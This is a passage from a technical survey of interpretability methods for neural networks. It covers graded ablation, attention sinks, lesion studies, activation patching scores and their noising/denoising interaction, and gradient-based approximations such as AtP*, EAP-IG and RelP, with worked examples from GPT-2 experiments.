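With η = 0.5, a weight of 0.1 falls to about 0.05, but a weight of 0.9 falls only to 0.82. The more a head concentrates on one position, the less a moderate scaling proportionally reduces its attention there. The lost weight moves to other positions, so the intervention adds information from them as well as removing information from the scaled position.

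### Flat curves for attention sinks

Attention sinks are positions that receive far more attention than their content seems to justify. In language models, disrupting them can make the output worse. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether image generators also depend on them. Their main model was Stable Diffusion 3, which turns a written prompt into an image by removing noise over a series of steps. In its middle layer, the strongest sink received on average about 9.5% of a head's attention.

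They varied the strength in two ways. In the first, they multiplied the sink's attention weight by 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.01 or 0 and rescaled the weights. In the second, they kept the attention weights unchanged and either moved the sink's value vector (the information that heads copy from it) towards the mean or replaced it with zero. Moving the vector halfway to the mean is equivalent to applying the soft ablation formula with s = 0.5.

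Both curves were flat. In the attention sweep, the average score for how well the image matched the prompt stayed within 0.001 of the intact score of about 0.33. Wu and Summa count a curve as flat if the average changes are small and the 95% confidence intervals include zero. But the sweep used only 32 prompts, and a small sample widens the intervals, which makes them more likely to include zero. All five intervals also extend beyond the 0.002 limit below which Wu and Summa treat changes as negligible, so the sweep is weak evidence of flatness.

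There is also some doubt about what the sweep suppressed. Wu and Summa verified the suppression by measuring attention to the first position in the sequence, which fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. But they found that the first position is almost never the strongest sink in this model.

Their main experiment provides better evidence. They located the strongest sink separately for each head and step and removed it completely on 553 prompts. The matching score changed by −0.0005, with an interval from −0.0017 to 0.0007, which this time lies entirely within the limit. By this measure, the sink appears unnecessary for matching the prompt.

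When all heads ignored the same position, removing the strongest sink changed the image about six times as much as removing a random position, on a standard measure of visual difference. A model trained to predict human preferences gave images lower scores when 10 sinks were removed than when 10 random positions were, and the gap was four times as large when 50 were removed. Varying the number of sinks removed therefore revealed a dependence on sinks that varying the strength of one sink did not.

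### Graded damage to weights

Lesion studies borrow their methods from research on brain damage and often vary the severity of the damage by changing how many weights they damage. Roll and colleagues trace the approach to work in the early 1990s by Geoffrey Hinton, David Plaut and Tim Shallice, who damaged small networks to different degrees and reproduced reading errors seen in patients.

Roll and colleagues damaged one weight matrix at a time in five language models of about 1 billion parameters, setting a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its weights to zero. This differs from scaling the matrix's output. Suppose an output is the sum of terms W_j x_j, each a weight times an input, and each weight survives with probability s. Across possible choices of surviving weights, the output then has

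mean = s ΣW_j x_j  and  variance = s(1 − s) ΣW_j² x_j²

On average, the damage scales the output by s, but it also adds a random error whose variance is largest when half the weights survive and zero when all or none do. Performance could therefore dip at intermediate severities because the surviving weights produce a distorted signal, even if scaling down the same output would do no harm.

The result also depends on which matrix is damaged. Some of the matrices that Roll and colleagues damaged compute an attention head's queries or keys. Setting all the query weights to zero makes every match score equal, so the head spreads its attention evenly. The head still adds information to the stream, so completely damaging these weights does not knock it out.

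To compare attention with MLP blocks, Roll and colleagues had a language model check the damaged models' answers for 21 symptoms of aphasia, the language impairment that can follow a stroke. Damage to MLP blocks more often produced vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention mainly affected fluency and the forms of words. The two symptom profiles were 3.73 percentage points apart across all severities and 8.05 points apart after complete damage, although the confidence intervals overlap. The difference had the same direction at all four severities, so partial damage seems to have produced a weaker form of the same contrast.

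Partial damage across several layers can impair a model more than complete damage to a component in one layer. In a model with 7 billion parameters, destroying one component in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Removing 25% of one kind of MLP weight in several layers at once produced repetition loops in 41% of responses, while doing the same to the weights that compute attention keys produced them in 2%.

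Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, used noise instead. They asked LLaVA 1.6, a model that handles images and text, to name 158 pictures that it had named correctly when intact. In one layer at a time, they multiplied between 10% and 100% of the weights by 1 + ε, where ε is a random number with mean zero and a standard deviation σ between 1.1 and 2.0. They measured severity by multiplying σ by the share of weights changed.

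Correct naming fell steadily from 96.5% at the lowest severity to 0.6% at the highest, passing 50% at a severity of 0.73. This overall curve averages over layers that fail in different ways. Damage to late layers first led the model to name related objects and later to produce non-words, while damage to early layers caused a much quicker collapse.

This noise adds errors that are typically larger than the weights, but it does not weaken a layer on average because the mean of 1 + ε is 1. Yang and colleagues therefore measured how much corruption the model can tolerate when naming pictures. Corrupting a layer could impair naming by sending false information to the rest of the model, even if the model could name pictures without that layer.

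### Scale factors chosen by training or by input

The factor s can be learned instead of taken from a fixed grid, and it can exceed 1. In 2024 Niklas Stoehr and colleagues introduced ActivScalar, a method that uses gradients to learn scale factors that correct particular errors. These factors show how to change an answer, but on their own they do not show what the intact model relied on. Other methods learn such factors as masks during training.

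In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) selected neurons in GPT-2 models that were more active on a task than on neutral text, multiplied their outputs by a factor above 1, and measured the probability of the right answer. Across 12 tasks, the gains were largest where that probability started low. The average relative gain was 27.85% when it started below 0.07, and rarely exceeded 7% when it started above 0.10. They infer that the neurons are underused on the low-probability tasks and already saturated on the others.

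Measuring gains in relative terms explains part of this pattern, because the same small increase in log-odds produces about twice the relative gain for a probability near zero as for one of 0.5. The absolute gains are also small. On the arithmetic tasks, the initial probabilities were at most 0.026, so a 70% improvement would raise them to at most 0.044.

Amplification can still help interpret a strength curve. If the curve is smooth, a slight increase above s = 1 should help about as much as a slight decrease hurts. If a behaviour neither improves with amplification nor worsens with slight weakening, it may be saturated, so only a much stronger reduction could show whether the component is necessary. Factors of 2 or 3 are too large for this comparison because they can disrupt later layers. Akhtar and colleagues found that amplifying arithmetic neurons in layer 8 lowered performance on a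 poetry task by 8 to 12 percentage points.

A different approach makes the factor depend on the input. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, wanted to remove one concept from neurons that respond to several. For each neuron, they estimate how common each activation value is when a given concept is present. If x is the current value and π(x) is the probability that it came from the target concept, they replace x with

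[1 − π(x)] x

The method gives every concept the same prior probability and leaves values far from the target concept's average unchanged. Suppose the target concept is sports, and the probability density of a neuron's current value is three times as high in sports articles as the sum of its densities in all the other topics. Then π(x) is 0.75, and the method keeps a quarter of the activation. A value that is rare in sports articles stays almost intact.

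Fereidouni and colleagues score an intervention by how much it reduces accuracy on the target concept, minus the average reduction on other concepts. By this measure, partial suppression beat complete removal in most cases. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of suppression strength, because complete removal was applied only to neurons highly active for the concept, while partial suppression adjusted every neuron in the layer.

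Selective attenuation is useful when a knockout would disrupt several concepts at once, because a large loss after the knockout could come from disrupting any of them. But the weakened value still depends on x, so if the behaviour survives, the model may be using what remains of the signal. In that respect, selective attenuation is weaker evidence that a component is unnecessary than a hard knockout with the same result.

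### Choosing how much to remove

Partial interventions are most informative when the strongest one destroys the behaviour wherever it is applied. In the picture-naming experiment, the highest severity left only 0.6% of answers correct on average, so accuracy could differ little between layers. The differences appeared under milder damage. Averaged over all severities, accuracy was 20.2% when the damage was in the first layer and 71.9% when it was in the last.

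Partial removal can also reveal an effect that a knockout misses. In the third invented curve, halving the component's output harms the behaviour but removing it does not. Such a loss at half strength would show that the intact behaviour is sensitive to the component's output, but not that the component is necessary, since the behaviour survives without it. A sweep that stops at s = 0.5 or 0.25 cannot establish whether a component is necessary, because the behaviour may recover by s = 0, as it does here, or stay unchanged until just above zero and then fail.

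Components are also hard to compare at the same s, because soft ablation moves an activation by (1 − s)(a − b). Halving a head therefore changes the stream much more when the head's output is far from the replacement value than when it is close. This distance also varies between inputs, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that mean ablation of a single name mover is a different dose on different prompts.

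## Activation patching scores

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a second prompt. If the two prompts differ in a single detail, the change in the output measures how much the component's response to that detail affects the output. Counterfactual ablation is one direction of this procedure; the other starts from a run in which the behaviour is absent and tests which component restores it.

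### The three runs

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains the procedure with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". With the first as the clean prompt and the second as the counterfactual prompt, the researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
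2. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and record its output.
3. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean value. The later layers compute from there.

If the output of the third run moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the clean activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and later layers can use it. The first two runs can be reused for every component, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on one pair of prompts takes 146 runs. Researchers usually copy activations position by position, which requires the two prompts to have the same number of tokens.

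A component might carry half of the information that later layers need, in which case restoring it alone would not change the output. An unchanged output therefore doesn't imply that the relevant information lies elsewhere, contrary to *PatchLens*.

### The recovery score

Let m be the measure of behaviour, usually the logit difference between the two prompts' answers. Researchers divide the effect of the patch by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

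R = (m_patched − m_counterfactual) / (m_clean − m_counterfactual)

Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the counterfactual prompt. If the patch raises this difference from −4 to 0, R is 4/8, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch left the difference unchanged, and a score of 1 means it restored the difference to its value on the clean prompt.

R can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative when the clean activation pushes the output further towards the counterfactual answer, as the negative name movers do on IOI. It exceeds 1 when the patched run favours the clean answer more strongly than the clean run does. This can happen because the clean run also activates components that oppose the answer, while in the patched run those components start from their counterfactual state. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language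 Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) report a score of 1.04 from restoring the S-inhibition heads together. The scores of separate components therefore need not add up to 1, and a component with a score of 0.6 does not account for 60% of the behaviour.

The score is also unstable when the gap is small, because tiny changes then produce very large percentages (*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, 2026). Suppose a patch moves the measure by 0.2 on each of two pairs of prompts, one with a gap of 8 and one with a gap of 0.1. The two scores are 0.025 and 2, and their mean is about 1, which looks like full recovery. Dividing the average change by the average gap instead gives about 0.05.

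*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge* avoids the division by counting how often the patched model still ranks a text by the right author above one by another author. A change too small to reverse a ranking does not affect this count. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) uses the division only to put different components on a comparable scale, and notes that a full effect need not equal 1.

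### Noising and denoising

The three runs above put a clean value into a counterfactual run, which is called denoising. Noising puts a counterfactual value into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as the test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as the test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Nadaf (2026) uses the same labels in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the models that score answers during chatbot training.

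The labels fit Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, because noising starts with the cause and the outcome both present, and denoising starts with both absent. Noising therefore tests necessity, but only whether the component is necessary when everything upstream and alongside it is clean.

The two patching directions correspond to breaking and restoring components in Heimersheim and Nanda's AND and OR gates. In these gates, components A and B feed into component C, and only C affects the output directly.

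| Circuit | Noising one at a time finds | Denoising one at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | A, B and C | C |
| C = A OR B | C | A, B and C |

As with the lamp's switches, each direction misses an input that cannot change the output by itself.

A component's position in the network also affects its patching scores. In another of their examples, a toy circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The counterfactual prompts are random words. Noising identifies both words' embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the result of every earlier step. A high denoising score for a late component is therefore no evidence that the model could do without the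 earlier ones.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the connections between components by which direction finds them. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, and one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate. The paper adds a third type, the adder, whose inputs contribute independently. Both directions find an adder's connections.

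To check these labels on IOI in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections into the same component. With AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. With OR gates, removing one had little effect. With adders, removing two did much more damage than removing one. Inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, while inputs to an AND gate typically came from components with different functions.

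This classification turns differences of degree into yes-or-no labels, so its results depend on each search's cut-off. If one search returns many more connections than the other, the method mislabels some adders as AND or OR gates. Chen and colleagues therefore made both searches return about the same number of connections. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same rule to study how circuits change during further training.

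### How the measure changes the ranking

Zhang and Nanda were the first to systematically compare patching methods, using denoising throughout. In their main IOI experiment, the counterfactual prompt replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which made "John" the right answer. They patched each head of GPT-2 small on 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

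Logit difference detected both negative name movers, but the probability of "Mary" missed head 11.10 because a probability cannot fall below zero. "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03 in the counterfactual run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 threshold for detecting a harmful head. When the researchers replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer started at 0.0005, and probability missed both negative heads while logit difference still detected them.

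Probability also exaggerates differences between components that do similar things. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. So the same component can look trivial or decisive depending on what the rest of the model contributes. Logit difference avoids most of this problem because components add to it roughly linearly.

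The choice of measure can greatly change a ranking. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks at each token of the subject's name. The total effect at the last token was 4.33 times the total at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they made the counterfactual by adding noise to the name, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability but the smaller effect by logit difference.

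Logit difference can also mislead when a patch damages the model. In the example with Paris and Rome, the counterfactual run has a logit difference of −4. A patch that damaged the model so badly that both cities had the same logit would raise the difference to 0, giving a recovery score of 0.5 without restoring any knowledge of the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers' logits separately. They also recommend computing several measures, and they trust logit difference most when the measures disagree.

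Some tasks need a different measure. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports the difference between two answers' probabilities as well as their logit difference, because other tokens sometimes take up much of the total probability. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) studies models that read numbers off bar charts. A number can take several tokens, and the first digit alone might not distinguish the two answers, so the paper adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each answer.

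### How the counterfactual prompt changes the ranking

The post *how to think about activation patching*, on the forum LessWrong, recommends using prompts that differ only in the key detail, because a single sentence activates many circuits at once. The other circuits then behave the same way in both runs, so patching doesn't disturb them.

The same feature limits what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that establish that the answer is a country. Those components have nearly the same activation on both prompts, so patching barely changes it. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a component is unnecessary for the behaviour as a whole. Later theorems make this limit exact.

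*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) states that the counterfactual prompt essentially defines the task. Its experiments on multiple-choice questions use two counterfactuals, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content.

The choice of counterfactual can determine whether patching finds a circuit's most important heads. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", they missed two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, under every measure they tried. They then kept the second "John" and replaced the first two names with unrelated ones. Measured by logit difference, patching detected exactly five heads: the three name movers and the two negative name movers. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the first counterfactual traces which name is the indirect object, while the second traces where the model processes the names themselves.

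Adding noise to a word instead of replacing it can disrupt more than the intended information. On clean IOI sentences, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention between the right name (26%) and the wrong one (21%). Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 when the counterfactual was an ordinary IOI sentence. The noise may therefore have damaged the mechanism itself, which would make a head that works well look ineffective.

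Prompts that differ in almost every word raise a similar problem. Nadaf patched between a good and a bad answer to the same question in two reward models with 8 billion parameters. In one model, on a question about helpfulness, the last three MLP blocks made the largest direct contributions to the score but had almost no patching effect, while the first two MLP blocks had the largest patching effects. Nadaf argues that parallel routes can compensate for a late block, but nothing later can replace what an early block supplies. However, the two answers usually have different words at the same positions, so patching an early block also inserts information about the wrong words. Each comparison used only one pair of answers, which is too few to decide between the two explanations.

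### The interaction in a noising score

In June 2026 Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked out exactly how the scores from the two directions differ. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the counterfactual prompt, M the component and Y the logit difference. Y(a, M(a′)) is the result of a clean run in which M takes its counterfactual value. There are four possible runs:

| | Component clean | Component counterfactual |
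|---|---|---|
| Rest clean | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Rest counterfactual | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) |

Here "rest" means everything added to the component's output in the residual stream, such as the incoming stream and the outputs of the layer's other heads. Later layers recompute their activations in every run.

Noising compares the two runs in the top row, and denoising compares the two in the bottom row:

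noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The denoising effect is the pure indirect effect (PIE), which is what the component's clean value achieves on its own while everything that bypasses it stays counterfactual. Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect leaves the interaction:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Therefore:

noising effect = PIE + INT

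The interaction measures how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model goes from counterfactual to clean. For gates that output 1 when on and 0 when off, the interaction for one input is +1 in an AND gate and −1 in an OR gate. In an adder it is 0, so the two patching directions agree.

The best example is name mover 9.9, which the paper writes as L9H9. Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged its effects over 1,000 pairs of prompts, using counterfactuals that replaced every name with a new one. Denoising raised the logit difference by 2.575, and the interaction was −2.281. The noising effect was therefore

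2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294

Noising head 9.9 has only 11% of the effect of denoising it. In the counterfactual run, no other head promotes "Mary", so restoring 9.9 makes a large difference. In the clean run, other heads also promote "Mary", and later heads can respond to the loss of 9.9. The small noising effect correctly measures how much the intact model loses without this head, but it is a poor guide to how much the head contributes.

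S-inhibition head 8.6 shows the reverse, with a denoising effect of −0.021 and a noising effect of 1.214, the largest of any head. This head steers the name movers away from "John". The counterfactual sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so steering the name movers there can have little effect on the logit difference between those names.

Averaging the two directions hides these differences. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports such an average, divided by the gap between the unpatched runs. Before division, the average equals the pure effect plus half the interaction. For head 9.9, it would be about 1.43, although the two directions differ ninefold.

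### Distance and curvature

The size of the interaction depends on how far apart the two prompts' activations are and on how nonlinear the later layers are. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and counterfactual outputs, and δ_B the corresponding difference in everything that bypasses it. Let Ψ(z) be the logit difference that the later layers compute from the stream z. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

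|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ(z)‖

The first two factors are distances, and the third is the greatest curvature of Ψ (how fast its slope changes) over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs.

The proof compares the noising and denoising effects. Each is the total change in Ψ as the component moves from its counterfactual to its clean value, with the rest held clean for the noising effect and counterfactual for the denoising effect. The two can differ only if the slope of Ψ in the component's direction changes as the rest moves, and the second derivative measures that change. The interaction is exactly this second derivative averaged over the parallelogram and multiplied by the movements of the component and the rest.

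For example, suppose the stream is one-dimensional and starts at 0, the component adds 1, and the rest adds 2. Let Ψ(z) = z²/2, which has a curvature of 1 everywhere. The denoising effect is Ψ(1) − Ψ(0) = 0.5, and the noising effect is Ψ(3) − Ψ(2) = 2.5. The interaction is the difference between them, 2, which equals the product of the two additions and the curvature, 1 × 2 × 1. The interaction would be zero if Ψ were a straight line, or if either the component or the rest were the same on both prompts.

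The formula gives only an upper limit on the interaction. The interaction can be small even when the distances are large, because the later layers may curve mainly in other directions, or positive and negative curvature may cancel out.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared the component rankings from the two directions. For subject-verb agreement, the rank correlation was 0.996, so the two rankings were nearly the same. For IOI, it was 0.919 with close counterfactuals, which swap names within the task, and 0.509 with distant ones, which replace all the names. For IOI in GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15.

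The bound would lead us to expect the drop from 0.919 to 0.509, since the task stayed the same and the distance grew. The disagreement is even worse among the heads that matter most. With the distant counterfactual, the published values for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit give a rank correlation of only about 0.17.

### What each direction under-ranks

The table shows six of those heads. The number in brackets is each head's rank among all 144, from most helpful to most harmful.

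| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

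Noising ranks a head too low when other heads can do its work. Four of the eight backup name movers behave much like the name movers. Denoising ranks these four between 4th and 12th, while noising ranks them between 15th and 128th. Head 9.6, one of the three main name movers, falls even further, from 2nd to 142nd, because replacing its output in the clean run raises the logit difference. Someone who ranked heads by noising alone would conclude that this head harms performance.

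Denoising ranks heads too low if they affect the output only through other heads. Nine heads in the circuit help detect that "John" has occurred twice. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them there, head 5.5, at 19th. The distant counterfactual contains no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads gives the rest of the circuit almost no information it can use.

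Removing the interaction and ranking heads by pure effect alone gives the denoising ranking, which misses the heads that detect the repetition. Using a close counterfactual shrinks the interaction, but noising then leaves all four induction heads, a subset of the nine, out of the top 26. These heads matter almost entirely through their interaction with the rest of the circuit. Measuring one head's effect under every possible state of the other 143 would account for all the interactions, but there are too many combinations to test.

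Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore keep the interaction as a diagnostic. They find three patterns in the IOI circuit:

- A negative interaction with a positive pure effect suggests that other heads partly cover the head's work. The name movers and most of the backups fit this pattern.
- A positive interaction with a pure effect near zero suggests that the head depends on other heads to have any effect. The heads that detect repetition fit this pattern, and the S-inhibition heads come close.
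- A positive interaction with a negative pure effect marks a harmful head whose damage other heads partly offset. The negative name movers fit this pattern.

These patterns largely match the roles that Wang and colleagues had established by other means, which is good evidence that the interaction reflects real structure in the network. They also help in judging necessity. When a component has a small noising effect and a large negative interaction, the model can work without it while the rest is intact, but the component may matter much more once others fail.

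The interaction score does not show which other components are involved. Finding them requires removing components together. The score's sign also does not determine the kind of relationship, since the negative name movers and the heads that detect repetition both have positive interactions for different reasons. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add that the IOI circuit has unusually distinct groups of heads. In a network without such groups, each score would mix several relationships and be hard to interpret.

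The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean, so a ranking based on one pair could be badly wrong. The decomposition applies only when the replacement value comes from a real counterfactual run. Mean ablation inserts a value that no input produces, so it has no matching denoising run for calculating an interaction.

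## Gradient estimates of intervention effects

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each component, because each changed activation requires recomputing the later layers. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not for the individual neurons of a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so testing them all on one pair of prompts would take 2.7 billion runs.

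Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, estimates all the effects together. Let z be a component's activation on the clean prompt, z′ its activation on the counterfactual prompt, and ∇Y(z) the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation in the clean run. Then

noising effect ≈ ∇Y(z) · (z − z′)

One run on each prompt gives every z and z′, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so the number of passes is the same for ten components or a billion. The estimate is the slope of the strength curve at full strength, with z′ as the replacement value. Taking the gradient in the counterfactual run instead estimates the denoising effect.

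### A good estimate and a bad one

Attention weights show both cases. If a patch changes only one key, the weight on that position is a sigmoid function of its match score q, measured relative to the other positions:

w(q) = 1 / (1 + e^(−q)), with slope w(1 − w)

Suppose the behaviour Y is simply w, and the counterfactual prompt gives q = 0, so that w falls to 0.5.

| Clean score q | Clean weight | Slope there | Estimated effect | Exact effect |
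|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.235 | 0.118 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.0005 | 0.500 |

With a clean score of 0.5, the estimate is about 4% too low. With a clean score of 10, the attention weight is saturated, so small changes in q barely move it and the estimate is practically zero, even though the patch halves the weight. The gradient from the counterfactual run overestimates the effect. Its slope of 0.25 over a distance of 10 predicts a change of 2.5, but an attention weight can change by at most 1.

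### AtP* and its two repairs

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* to fix two causes of missed components, one of which is saturated attention. For each patched query or key, AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from the weights onward. In the example above, it would get the full change of 0.5. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

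The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so the exact total effect is 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect part is 10% too large, the estimated total effect is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

AtP* counters this with GradDrop, which runs the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. GradDrop adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Here, blocking the layer that carries the indirect part gives 1.00, and blocking each of the ten unrelated layers gives 0.01, so the score is 1.10/11, or 0.10. This matches the exact effect only by coincidence, but the component no longer ranks near the bottom.

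Blocking the gradient through a layer amounts to holding that layer's output at its clean value. GradDrop therefore estimates the average size of the noising effect in models where one layer cannot respond to the patch. Even if the later layer offset the whole direct effect, making the exact effect zero, the component would still score about 0.09. The score also doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative.

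In tests on the language model Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention components came from using the exact attention weights. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

### EAP-IG and the path it follows

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same product to a connection between two components, multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single gradient with an average, using a technique called integrated gradients. If e and e′ are the token embeddings of the clean and counterfactual prompts, the EAP-IG score of the connection from u to v is

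(z_u − z_u′) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v Y(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

The model runs on m blends of the two prompts, and Hanna and colleagues found that five were enough. Averaging the gradients across blends helps with saturation because some blends lie where the curve is not flat. If q moves evenly from 0 to 10 in the sigmoid example, five steps of this kind give an estimate of 0.25, half the exact effect. Using the slope at the middle of each step instead gives 0.499. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that estimates from midpoint gradients are close to the exact effect of patching a whole state. When each pair of prompts appears in both directions, the leading error of ordinary attribution patching is twice that of the midpoint estimate and has the opposite sign.

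However, the EAP-IG path runs between whole prompts, so every component changes at once. This matters when components interact. Take two components x and y, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, in smooth versions of the AND and OR gates:

| Gate | Noising x | Denoising x | Average slope with x and y moving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: Y = xy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| OR: Y = x + y − xy | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

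The slope for x at a fraction t of the way along the path is t in the AND gate and 1 − t in the OR gate, so it averages 0.5 in both. EAP-IG would therefore give the same score to a component whose removal destroys the behaviour and to one whose removal changes nothing. In these gates, the score is the mean of the noising and denoising effects.

To match noising, an integration path has to change one component and leave the rest of the input clean. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that integrating along such a path recovers the exact effect. But this takes more computation than the exact patching it is meant to replace. With ten steps, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B need 10,240 backward passes per prompt, whereas exact patching needs 1,024 forward passes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also tests a compromise that interpolates the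 activations of one layer at a time.

EAP-IG also works with the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, which Li and Janson use to score ablations. This divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and plain attribution patching would give every component a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem because it takes gradients on blended prompts, where the gradient is not zero.

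### RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching (RelP), which keeps the single backward pass but changes its rules. RelP treats the scale factor of each normalisation layer as a constant, and it treats activation functions such as GELU similarly. GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x. RelP holds Φ(x) constant, so the backward pass multiplies by Φ(x) instead of GELU's true slope.

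That coefficient equals the average slope of GELU between 0 and x. At each activation function, RelP therefore implicitly averages the slope over a path from zero to the clean value, rather than over a path between the two prompts. For x = 1, the coefficient is 0.841, while the slope at x is 1.083. If the counterfactual value is 0, RelP gives the correct change in output, 0.841. If the counterfactual value is −1, the correct change is 1.00, but RelP gives 1.68 and the gradient gives 2.17.

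The table sets out what each score approximates.

| Score | Where it takes the slopes | Intervention it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Clean run | Noising one component |
| AtP* | Clean run, with exact attention weights and one layer blocked at a time | Size of the noising effect when one layer cannot respond |
| Integration for one component | From z to z′, with the rest of the input clean | Noising, exactly if the steps are small enough |
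| EAP-IG on inputs | Between the embeddings of the two prompts | One connection's share of switching the whole prompt |
| EAP-IG on activations | Between the two activations of a layer | One component's share of noising the layer |
| RelP | Clean run, with average slopes from zero | Noising in a model with fixed gates and normalisation |

All of these gradient estimates multiply by z − z′, so they depend on the choice of counterfactual prompt as much as exact patching does. *Beyond Patching* notes that every version of EAP needs that prompt to be aligned with the clean one.

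### Agreement with exact patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models. Four of the models show the range of correlations, with attribution patching before the arrow and RelP after it:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
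| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models, but it was only moderately accurate in the largest model. These correlations overstate accuracy, since a score that was always twice too large would correlate perfectly.

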